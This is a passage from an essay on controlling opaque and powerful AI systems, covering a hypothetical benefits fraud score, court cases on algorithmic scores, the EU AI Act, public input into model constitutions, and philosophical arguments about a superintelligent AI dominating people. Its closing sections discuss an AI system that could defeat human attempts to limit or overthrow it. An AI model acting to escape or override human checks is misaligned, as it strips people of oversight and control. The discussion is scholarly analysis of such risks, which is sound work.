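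Someone also has to find out which claimants were honest. The office cannot count its wrongful refusals from its own records, because it recorded those people as suspected frauds. Independent inspectors would have to investigate a random sample of all applications, including approved ones, and publish their findings. Without that, the 2 per cent limit would be law on paper but would not rule in List's sense.

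Lovett's ignorability test is a rough way to judge the whole set of rules. With only the error limit, a landlord has reason to hesitate before letting a flat to a cleaner who relies on housing benefit. But if a tribunal reliably restores wrongly refused payments within a week, the landlord can ignore the score. Individual claimants therefore need the appeal, because the error limit protects them only as a group.

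### New conditions and new versions

A trial shows how a drug or program performed under the trial's conditions. Suppose a car factory closes and 3,000 people change employer and move house within two months. Few of the 80,000 old applications looked like theirs, and the score may be high for nearly all 3,000. The office could break the 2 per cent limit in that town for months before inspectors noticed at their annual inspection. Drug trials also leave out some patients, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. A benefits inspectorate would likewise need to keep collecting reports after it approved a score, and would need the power to suspend the score when applications stop resembling the ones it was tested on.

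The comparison with drugs is weaker when the product changes. This year's lithium tablets contain the same substance as last year's, but test results for one version of the fraud model may be of little use once the developer has retrained it. The law could require the office to use only versions that inspectors have tested, and to keep a copy of each so that a tribunal can rerun a disputed application. The drawback is that fraudsters change their methods while inspectors are still testing a new version.

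The 2026 amendment to the AI Act, in the official text on EUR-Lex, exempts high-risk systems from the new duties if they were on the market before those duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A developer and an inspector could easily disagree about whether retraining on another year of records is a significant change. The exemption also gives a developer a reason to keep an old design even when a better one is available.

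### The Houston teachers

A lawsuit over teachers' jobs in Houston, Texas, mainly concerned errors in a single case. From 2011 the school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. This measure made up half of a teacher's appraisal for several years, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. The district also aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

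SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which never checked or audited the scores. The teachers' own expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than any teacher. The district told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because that would require paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results. The judge reasoned that if each score depends on all the others, a teacher cannot be sure of her own without the data behind every colleague's.

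The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. When they wanted their own tests, the samples no longer existed. An appeal court held that a general description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for testing the samples. The Houston judge applied the same reasoning to the teachers, who knew in outline how EVAAS worked but could not test a particular score. The district replied that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The judge answered that, given the district's policy of removing low scorers, "it beggars belief" that any hearing officer would freely disregard the score. The same doubt applies to an investigator at the benefits office whose managers expect the score to be right.

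The judge let the teachers' claim that they had no fair procedure go forward, without finally deciding it, and dismissed their other claims. On those, the judge held that a government may use a "blunt" tool if it is rationally related to a legitimate aim, and that the rule about low scores was clear enough for teachers to understand. So using scores can be acceptable as a general policy, while a score can still be an unfair reason to fire someone who cannot check it.

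Under the judge's narrow standard, a score was "accurate" if SAS had applied its own formula correctly to the right data. The standard did not cover whether the formula measured good teaching, and an inscrutable system could meet it. If an independent laboratory reran the cleaner's application and also got 0.74, she would know that nobody had mistyped her income or tampered with the program, but not whether it made sense to treat people like her as likely frauds.

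In October 2017 the district settled. According to the announcement that the education historian Ravitch (2017) reprinted, it agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher unless the teacher could independently test or challenge the score. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The settlement protected teachers by limiting how the district could use the scores, even though SAS kept its program secret.

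### Dun & Bradstreet and Article 86

European law instead requires an explanation that the person affected can understand. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract at 10 euros a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, though, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the EU's highest court what the agency should tell her.

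On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, according to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, summarises this as a right to an explanation rather than to the algorithm itself. If the agency says that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to an authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against hers.

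The developer of the fraud score could meet part of this duty by telling the cleaner which 300 facts it used and that her score would have been 0.66 if she had lived longer at her address. Stating the "principles actually applied" would be harder, because an inscrutable model may have none that anyone can put into words. A strict court might bar an office from letting the system decide if the office cannot give a meaningful account. The office that chose the system would then bear the consequences of its inscrutability, which seems fair because a readable points formula was available.

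The Texan and European standards would catch different failures. An agency could give a customer a clear and plausible account that does not match what its program did, and only an independent rerun would expose the mismatch. A teacher could reproduce her score to the second decimal place without learning why it was low. A claimant with both rights would be better protected.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. According to RGPD's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision does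 not have to be fully automatic, so a benefits office could not avoid giving an explanation by having an official sign each refusal.

Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the text of Article 86 or the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the article belongs to a chapter on monitoring and remedies, which the amendment did not postpone. On a plain reading, then, the right in Article 86 already applies.

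A claimant who relied on Article 86 today could still have difficulty, because it covers only high-risk systems. The amendment postpones both the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists access to essential services among the fields with the later date in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The exemption for older systems might delay the right further, since public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. A court will probably have to decide how these provisions fit together. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, publishes an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect anyway, because the equivalent right in the GDPR overshadows it.

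Both European rights help a person prepare a challenge, but neither reverses a decision, so the cleaner would still need to go to the tribunal. Whether the public should also receive explanations is a separate question.

### A company's own charter

Companies that build AI systems have written many of the rules they work under. For example, a developer may state in a published safety policy that it will not release a model that fails certain tests. On the procedural view, this policy has the same weakness as the employer's first list of grounds for dismissal, because the company decides whether a model has passed and can rewrite the policy the week before a release.

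The same goes for principles that a company publishes for its models to follow. Lazar describes the first "constitution" that Anthropic used to train Claude, which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources. Its principles overlapped and conflicted, with no order of priority, and the model did most of the interpreting. Nobody could work out from the published document what Claude would refuse to do.

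A charter can bind a company more firmly if it gives power to people the managers do not control. Anthropic announced such an arrangement in 2023. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board, and stockholders elect the other directors.

A chief executive who ignored the safety policy would answer to a board, and the trustees, who have nothing to gain from a higher share price, could choose most of its directors. How far the trust binds the company depends on who can change it. Under the terms announced in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The check is therefore fairly firm if many stockholders with different aims hold the shares, but much weaker if a few large ones can agree among themselves.

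Outsiders have little means of enforcing any of this. Investors can sue a company that misled them when it sold them shares, but such a suit protects their investment. Someone harmed by a model cannot vote for the trustees or directors, and would not usually have a legal claim merely because the company broke its own policy. Lovett does not require that this person have a vote, but he requires the constraint to be reliable. A rule is less reliable if the only people who can enforce it lose little when the company breaks it.

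Lazar makes a different objection, using the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Lazar argues that it has no authority to govern, because the company created it unilaterally. On the procedural view, this origin would not matter if the company could no longer ignore or abolish the board.

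A legislature could make a company's published policy a firmer check by requiring the company to follow it, give notice of changes and let an outside inspector repeat its tests, with fines for any breach. The company would still write the policy and might respond by promising less, so the law would also have to set minimum requirements for the policy.

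## How affected people can control an opaque system

A law that held AI companies to their published policies would still let the companies write them. On the democratic view, the people a system affects should have a say in what those policies require, even if they do not understand the system. The claimants on the benefits office's board had such a say but still failed to protect people who move house often.

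The board needed figures on whom the office refused, and the power to send the developer back to try again. Understanding the model's two million weights would not have helped it much. People can control an opaque system without understanding how it works, provided that someone measures the results for them and the developer has to keep working until the results match their instruction.

### Whom the office owes an explanation

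Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people who govern with software owe an explanation first of all to the public. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who use software to govern others have power over them, and such power threatens freedom, equality and collective self-government even when its results are good.
2. To answer that threat, they must follow proper procedures and must have the right to use the power at all.
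3. The right to govern people comes from those people, who grant it through democratic processes.
4. Granting it is like giving consent. It counts for little if people do not know what they are agreeing to, and they cannot withdraw it if they cannot tell whether it is still in force.
5. People also cannot hold anyone to proper procedures without some way of telling whether that person followed them.
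6. So the governed must be able to find out whether those in power have the right to it and use it properly. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
7. They can find out only if those in power can explain their decisions.
8. Opaque systems make such explanations harder to give, and to that extent they undermine the authority of whoever governs with them.

Lazar supports the link between publicity and authority with an example. A town lets a computer pick 100 residents at random as special constables, tell them privately and keep no record. The next day a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish he did not drop. She may be a constable, but she cannot prove it and he cannot check, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority over him. The benefits office has a similar problem. Parliament authorised it to refuse fraudulent claims, but people cannot tell whether it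 is doing that if they cannot tell whether the score detects fraud or only unusual lives.

Because the right to govern comes from the whole political community, the office owes its explanation mainly to that community, and not only to the cleaner it refused. Suppose she had committed fraud and the office had caught her by a method that parliament never allowed. She might have no valid complaint, but everyone else would. The European rights to an explanation belong to the person a decision harms, so they would not cover the others' complaint. But Lazar does not require the office to explain every refusal, as long as it can explain how it decides in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow.

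That explanation should tell people which rules the office applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, who made each choice, and who authorized them to make it. It does not have to cover how the model works inside. Lazar's example is the Australian "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. An explanation of those decisions showed that the system averaged people's incomes without authorization. If someone earned 24,000 dollars in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, averaging makes it look as if she earned 2,000 dollars every month, so her benefits in the second half look like an overpayment.

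Robodebt had a readable rule that people could discover, but the fraud score has none. Lazar also asks whether a decision would stay the same if the data changed slightly and whether it depends on features that matter. Testers can investigate both questions without reading the weights. In the tests on the cleaner's application, either of two changes alone would have got her the benefit, but both together would not. No sensible reason for suspecting fraud would produce this pattern, so a citizen who learned of it would have grounds to object to the score without knowing how it was produced.

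Many people would still choose a medical treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has randomised trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that doctor and patient share, and that government by software often lacks all of these. When a judge keeps a defendant in custody because a program predicted another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. An opaque score is easier to defend at the benefits office than in a bail hearing, because investigators can establish whether a claimant was honest, but claimants do not share the office's interest in saving money.

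Another reply is that publishing how a score works helps fraudsters cheat it. Lazar would let the office explain itself in private to the public's representatives, as an army can explain its use of AI to elected overseers without informing the enemy. This is practical, but ordinary people then depend on representatives whose work they cannot see. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the score in secret would at least need members from the opposition.

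Lazar reaches all this without relying on non-domination. In a footnote, Lazar gives two reasons for preferring to speak of individual liberty (protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it), equality in social relations and collective self-determination. The first is that eliminating every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable. The second is that non-domination combines several concerns that explain more when kept apart. The first reason has less force against Lovett and Pettit, who treat domination as a matter of degree and do not demand protection against everything. The second has some merit. The cleaner may lose her rent money, officials may treat her as a suspect, and her country may be following a policy that nobody chose. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

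Collective self-determination also gives the public a reason to want explanations even if the results are good. Lazar imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does very well. She is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A country that relied on a model nobody could understand would be less self-determining in a somewhat similar way.

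### The dictator who explains everything

A government could explain everything it does and still do as it liked. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, imagines a dictator who tells his subjects when, how and why he will interfere with them. His subjects are well informed, but nothing forces him to serve their interests. Maas concludes that explanations are plausibly necessary for accountability but cannot be sufficient.

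Many researchers want the public to help design AI systems, but Maas points out that developers and the organisations that use their systems generally keep the power to decide and can ignore what participants tell them. Participants need what Maas calls "participation teeth", which are laws that include citizens in decisions about a system and give them the means to make developers take account of what they say.

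The claimants' board has no real power if the office can dissolve it, withhold the figures on refusals or postpone its meetings until after a new version of the system is in use. A law could fix the board's powers, give it a right to the figures and require the office to wait for its decision. These are all public rules and must meet the conditions that Lovett sets for any check. Democratic control therefore depends on procedure even more for an opaque system than for a minister. Claimants can often see what a minister has done to them, but an error spread across thousands of scores shows up only if a rule requires someone to tally the results.

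The two views still differ about what the rules are for. On the procedural view, a law that gave the same powers to an independent inspector would work just as well, provided it bound the office as firmly. On the democratic view, the law has to enable the claimants, or the public as a whole, to direct the office.

Maas goes too far in saying that laws from a democratically legitimate body, together with citizens' active input, guarantee that systems will serve citizens' best interests. A majority can pass a law that treats claimants badly. People may also be able to enforce control without law, by acting together. The twelve families on the stream controlled their gatekeeper through a shared understanding that everyone would turn out against him, and a chatbot's users might control its maker in a similar way if they could all leave together. But a million strangers would find that much harder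 to arrange than twelve neighbours, and benefit claimants have no other office to go to.

### What each form of control lets people change

People can control the benefits office through individual appeals, a claimants' veto, a citizens' assembly or the legislature. These methods differ in what people can change and how much they have to know.

| Form of control | What it lets people change | What they need to know | Its main limit at the benefits office |
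|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | One person's refusal | The facts of her own case | The score stays the same for everyone else |
| Veto by claimants | Whether the office may adopt a new version | Whom the new version would refuse | They can block a version but cannot write a better one |
| Citizens' assembly | Whatever question it has the power to settle, such as the cut-off | What each option would cost, and whom | Few of its members will be claimants |
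| Legislature | The whole scheme, including the powers of tribunals, panels and assemblies | Whether the scheme is working | It has little time for details, and claimants are a minority of voters |

An appeal requires the least from the cleaner, who only has to show that she is honest, but it also changes the least. If she wins, the office pays her but keeps using the score that led it to wrongly refuse her, and the tribunal may never notice that many of the people who come before it are cleaners.

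A veto lets affected people block changes to the system itself. Suppose the developer offers a new version that would cut wrongful refusals from 900 to 700 a year but raise them among frequent movers from 100 to 160. A claimants' panel could block it on the movers' behalf. The office would then keep the old version, and 200 more honest people would lose their benefit each year than under the new one. The panel might prefer a version that helped both groups, but it could not use a veto to make anyone build one. Some claimants are also fraudsters, who would veto any version that caught them. It would therefore be safer to let the panel suspend a new version until inspectors have published whom it refuses, and to let parliament overrule the panel if it gives reasons.

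A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen at random who hear witnesses and discuss a question before deciding it. It is well suited to choosing the cut-off for refusing a claim as suspected fraud. A lower cut-off stops more fraud but refuses more honest people, and anyone can have an informed view on whether that is worthwhile. A statistician's view deserves no extra weight. But if 5% of adults claim housing benefit, an assembly of 100 will have about five claimants. The other 95 may listen to them carefully and still care less about wrongful refusals than they would if their own rent were at risk.

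Only the legislature can abolish the score, or decide that the office should have bought the readable points formula. Voters have only loose control over the legislature, because they choose once every few years between parties that also disagree about taxes and hospitals, and they cannot vote separately on the cut-off. The legislature's most useful contribution may be to give the other bodies powers that the office cannot take back. It could let an assembly make a binding decision on the cut-off, let claimants suspend new versions, and leave individual refusals to the tribunal.

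### A model with a billion users

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that a billion people use, and has to decide how the chatbot should answer questions about elections, suicide or religion. Unlike the benefits office, which has a list of its claimants, the company knows only some of the people its model affects. It knows its users, but has no list of the others, such as job applicants whom an employer asks the chatbot to rank.

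Even in the United States, 38 per cent of adults surveyed in November 2025 said they never used AI for personal activities, down from 51 per cent that April, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Asking users what they want would leave these people out, and some may have stayed away because they object to how the systems behave.

An individual appeal can help a user whose account the company has closed. It does little about a slight slant across millions of answers, because no single answer harms anyone enough for them to appeal. A veto requires a group with a clear membership and a limited question. For example, people could reasonably have a veto over whether a company imitates their recorded voices. If every religious and political group could veto a chatbot's answers about itself, the chatbot could say very little about any of them.

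Legislatures can bind the company, but each answers to its own voters. The company's home country has the most power over it but no duty to consult foreigners. A small country can threaten to ban the chatbot, but a ban would deprive its people of the service and lose the company few customers. Under the all-affected principle, foreigners should have a say, but no legislature represents them.

An assembly could more easily include people from many countries. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would include about 40 Americans, and both users and non-users. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a global citizens' assembly, independent of both companies and governments, to help slow the development of the most powerful systems. They compare AI companies, and the American and Chinese governments, to hunters who must cooperate to catch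 a stag, but who will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. On this account, rivals would slow down if each could see the others doing so. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot assure a rival government that this is happening. An independent assembly might be more credible, but somebody would still have to make the companies and governments comply.

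The same gap appears in the aims of Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizens' deliberation central to international AI governance. The campaign wants everyone affected by community decisions about AI to inform those decisions. This would include people who now have no say, but it would not by itself give them control over the decisions.

Attention is also scarce, and a billion people cannot all set aside days to discuss a chatbot. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents, each starting from one person's views, deliberate for people who cannot be present. This could let far more people take part, but it also gives each of them another opaque system to control. A person who never reads what her agent agreed to has given up her share of control.

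### When the public helps to write a model's rules

In a 2023 experiment in public control of a chatbot, Anthropic and its partners asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative, what rules an AI system should follow. Participants could propose principles and vote on one another's through an online platform called Polis. According to DailyAI, they cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, or about 38 votes each, so a typical participant judged only a small share of the proposals. The organisers merged the statements with broad support into a "Public" constitution, and Anthropic estimated that about half of the values in it overlapped with those in the company's own constitution.

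The researchers then trained two models, one on each document. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. So letting the public write the rules need not make a model worse. However, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the principles most participants chose would govern the model even when the person using it had rejected them.

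OpenAI ran an exercise with wider geographic reach, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

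That figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. Participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model that applied the rules had already learned from data on human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges these limits, and adds that participants had to be able to read English and that it did not ask them whether its proposed changes matched what they meant. The company's internal reviewers had the final say on every point, and they adopted some changes, put off others and rejected the rest.

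OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it continues to invest in such exercises. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, finds that the large companies have explored democratic input without meaningfully adopting it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes as 79 pages setting out the company's own intentions for Claude's values and behaviour.

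In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. Their example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the democratic process does | How the persuasion rules come about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes them |
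| 1 | Informs the company | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them |
| 2 | Produces a full decision that applies by default | The public's rules take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them on grounds it fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Binds the company | The public's rules take effect, and the company can set them aside only if they prove infeasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition arises, such as a new model |
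| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues put the 2023 experiment at level 1. It informed Anthropic's work, and the company used one clause from it in training a released model. The experiment could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had announced beforehand how it would merge, accept or reject the public's principles, and level 3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them. By the same definitions, OpenAI's survey is at level 1, because OpenAI chose when to hold it, what to ask and what to do with the answers.

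Facebook's Oversight Board shows why the level alone is not enough to judge an arrangement. Ovadya and colleagues grade the board's decisions on individual posts at level 4 because they bind the company, while its advice on general policy reaches only level 1. But the board was not designed to represent the public, unlike the group in the 2023 experiment, which was representative but had hardly any power. The framework therefore also covers the quality of the process, including whether participants are well informed and whether the organisation can bind itself legally. The ability to make a legally binding commitment matters most for domination, because without one a company could announce a level 5 arrangement and abolish it days later, leaving the people who depended on it no better protected than the subjects of Maas's dictator.

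A publicly funded model might do better, because voters can hold an elected government accountable for it. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constitution for national models that citizens would keep revising, and uses Denmark as its example. The text would record disagreements about values that divide social groups and persist after informed discussion, and it would give the minority's wording the same standing as the majority's. Anyone could then see whether one group had lost in every revision and become the "sticky minority" that worries critics of majority rule. However, the proposal lets those who train and deploy the model decide how it should behave on contested points, so the minority's text might not change any of the model's answers.

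They tested the process on simulated citizens. The constitution stayed stable when half of the citizens had bad intentions, as long as those with good intentions held three quarters of the seats on the deciding body. This is encouraging evidence that the process can resist sabotage from outside, but the condition leaves out much of the problem, because a group that wanted to capture the constitution would try to take those seats.

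### The dispute over democratising AI

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that developers must listen to affected people in order to treat them as equals. On this view, people need a chance to be heard and decision-makers who are willing to consider their needs and who show it. Supporters of public control often argue instead that it will produce better systems. Wielinga and Buijsman think that argument is risky, because anyone who believes it should drop public control as soon as experts get better results without it.

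Wielinga and Buijsman support this with a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, who used an algorithm to divide goods among the members of small groups. People thought the algorithm fairer when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and depart from its recommendation, although 80 per cent of the groups ended up changing nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the groups may have found that the algorithm's division was the best available. The study also measured what people felt, and a company could make users feel heard without giving them any power. Still, the study fits Maas's argument well, since explanation alone did little and the power to change the division seems to have mattered even to people who did not use it.

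*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) distinguishes weak from strong public control of AI. Weak control covers only the state's own use of AI. The state must disclose its systems, as Helsinki and Amsterdam do in public registers, use them only under valid laws that voters can influence, and accept supervision by a body independent of the government. Strong control also covers private systems, and lets the public decide whether to allow AI at all in a field such as child protection. Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives the example of Kentucky, where officials withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but social work stayed automated and its staff had lost skills. An appeal against a wrong decision comes too late to prevent that kind of change, so the public has to be able to refuse a system before it is introduced.

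*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich 2022) opposes the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. The first of its five objections is that this demand rests on weak grounds. That is true for many decisions, since nobody needs an assembly to choose a chatbot's colour scheme or the order in which engineers fix minor faults. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (Noorman and Swierstra 2023) cites Himmelreich for the view that existing political institutions should provide democratic control. An elected parliament already represents people such as cleaners, and a new panel of volunteers with time to spare may represent them less well.

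Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts part of this, agreeing that democratic decisions take a lot of resources, so there should be few new bodies and the public need not guide every technical choice. New bodies can get their authority from an act of parliament and can hear from experts, but they need experts who disagree, because a single group could capture them. Ovadya and colleagues would reserve democratic processes for decisions that burden outsiders, that people cannot easily escape and that matter enough to justify the resources. They add that governments often act slowly and that AI crosses borders. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) go further in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, where they call eight common sceptical arguments misconceptions.

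Himmelreich's position is strongest for the benefits office, which a parliament, a tribunal and an inspectorate can control. The main task there is to make them do so properly. The position is weaker for a chatbot with a billion users, because existing institutions give foreign users no share in the decisions that matter most.

Even people who want more democracy have doubts about citizens' assemblies. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Han argue that enthusiasts imagine a politics without power, in which disinterested individuals reason together for a few weekends and then disband. Parties, unions and movements last longer, and people who lose today accept the result because they may win next time. They also note that President Macron's assemblies in France appear not to have cured public discontent.

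Their preferred model is the American debate over an algorithm for allocating kidneys to transplant patients, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code*. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but had to make room for patients and donor families. The participants took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. The hard questions were about how much weight to give factors such as age and medical history, so patients could take part without becoming programmers.

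A chatbot company that releases several models a year will not wait ten years for a compromise. But the values at stake change more slowly than the models, so a lasting organisation of claimants or patients could decide once what it wants and apply that to each new version. An assembly could still help with a single trade-off, such as the cut-off for the fraud score. After it ended, the claimants' organisation could check whether the office followed the assembly's decision.

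### Opinion and control

Large majorities can agree about AI without controlling it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four per cent, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

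This poll is good evidence of what Americans think, but the answers don't specify what companies should do. One person who answers "too fast" may want a ban, and another may want a few months of extra testing. Companies also didn't have to change their plans because of the answers. Voters could seek binding rules through Congress, but 39 per cent of those polled trusted neither party to handle AI well.

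The companies might slow down anyway. Landemore and Tang recount that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. If both companies do slow down, most Americans will get what they told pollsters they wanted, but the slowdown will last only as long as the companies choose to continue it.

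## Systems more capable than the people who check them

Congress could force AI companies to slow down, because courts can fine a company and police can arrest its directors. Some philosophers worry about a system that no court or police force could restrain. The fraud score has no aims of its own, but a more advanced system might act on its own beliefs and desires, and so count as an agent that can dominate people. It might also be better than people at almost everything, including keeping it in check.

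In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of a future controlled by computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have since asked how to make a friendly AI, one that would care about human welfare. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would be unfree even if those researchers succeeded.

### A friendly master

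The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody has an arbitrary power to interfere in their choices, whether or not anyone uses it.
2. Power is arbitrary unless something forces its holder to track the interests of the people affected, as those people see them.
3. A superintelligent system, which would far exceed human beings in almost every kind of thinking, would have the power to interfere in everyone's choices.
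4. Benevolence would not force it to track their interests, because it could do otherwise if it wanted to.
5. Consulting people would not be enough either, unless they could stop it when its reasons failed to convince them.
6. Citizens can stop a government because, in the last resort, they can overthrow it.
7. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligent system, because it could use its intelligence to defeat attempts to limit its power.
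8. So even a friendly superintelligent system would dominate everyone.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks AI research may lead to such a system has a strong reason to want that research to stop.

Step 5 answers the proposal that AI should carry out human decisions instead of making its own. Suppose a system asks a city's residents whether they want a tram line, listens to their debate, and builds the line after they vote for it. The residents control the system only if they can also reject a line it thinks they need, and make it obey. In Sparrow's phrase, power must be "hostage to reason", which means that whoever holds it must listen to people and stop if they remain unconvinced.

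People can overthrow a government partly because it needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. A system that could do all their work would be harder to remove, even if it were no more intelligent than a cabinet of ministers. But the argument depends heavily on step 7, which Sparrow takes from other writers on superintelligence and calls an "article of faith" among them. If people could reliably restrain such a system, the conclusion would not follow.

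### Would God dominate us too?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) grants that a friendly superintelligent system would dominate people but doubts that this must be bad. Luck tests the argument against such a system by applying it to God, understood as a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good. God's goodness would not force him to respect our choices. He might consult us, but we could not remove him if we disagreed, and we could hardly look him in the eye as equals. So if the argument is sound, we should also hope that God does not exist, and anyone who would welcome God's existence has to reject one of its premises.

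Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free by comparing two futures. In both, a friendly system helps humanity become rich and decadent, and people decide to attack alien civilisations before those civilisations can threaten their luxury. In the first future, the system cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the system can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck considers the second future better, even though the system dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when interfering is right.

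Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing every opportunity for parents to misuse their power would deprive children of care and intimacy. Gheaus still wants children to be raised in the least dominating way compatible with those goods.

Some philosophers would accept the conclusion about God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism* covers arguments for anti-theism, the view that God's existence would be bad, and arguments for the opposite view. So not everyone who accepts the argument about AI will find the comparison troubling.

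The comparison with God also fails in two ways that matter for deciding what to build. God is good by definition, whereas people would have to establish that a system was friendly before giving it power they could not take back. Developers also decide whether to build a system, while nobody decides whether God exists. Someone could be glad to live under a perfectly good ruler who already existed and still think it reckless to build a ruler in the hope that it would turn out that way.

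The story about the aliens gives a good reason to restrain humanity, which republicans accept because they want laws to restrain violent people. But it gives no reason to leave the restrainer unchecked. The aliens would have no more control over the system than humans do, and no protection from it if its goals changed. The example of parents has a similar weakness. Parents face outside checks, and children grow up, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligent system. Luck acknowledges that adults differ from children in relevant ways.

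Luck concludes that losing freedom to the right kind of agent need not be bad, but is not confident that a real system would be that kind of agent. Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances have reason to accept life as an AI's pets. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much freedom should count against other goods. Neither gives a reason to think that an AI's benevolence is a check on its power.

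### If public rules were enough

Sparrow and Luck both use the democratic definition of arbitrary power. Sparrow follows Pettit in requiring that people be able to contest decisions effectively. Luck quotes Arnold and Harris, who call power arbitrary unless effective rules and procedures reliably constrain it and "give A control" over it, where A is the person subject to that power. Without the clause about control, their definition is close to the one Lovett defends.

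Suppose a country puts a superintelligent system in charge of its electricity grid. A published rule forbids the system to cut off any hospital, or to cut off any home for more than two hours a day. On the procedural view, if something reliably enforces this rule, the system's power over the supply is non-arbitrary to that extent, so residents do not need a vote on how it runs the grid. Nor do they need to worry about how the system is disposed toward them, because their heating would not depend on it. Steps 5 and 6 of the argument then no longer apply, and the remaining question is who enforces the rule.

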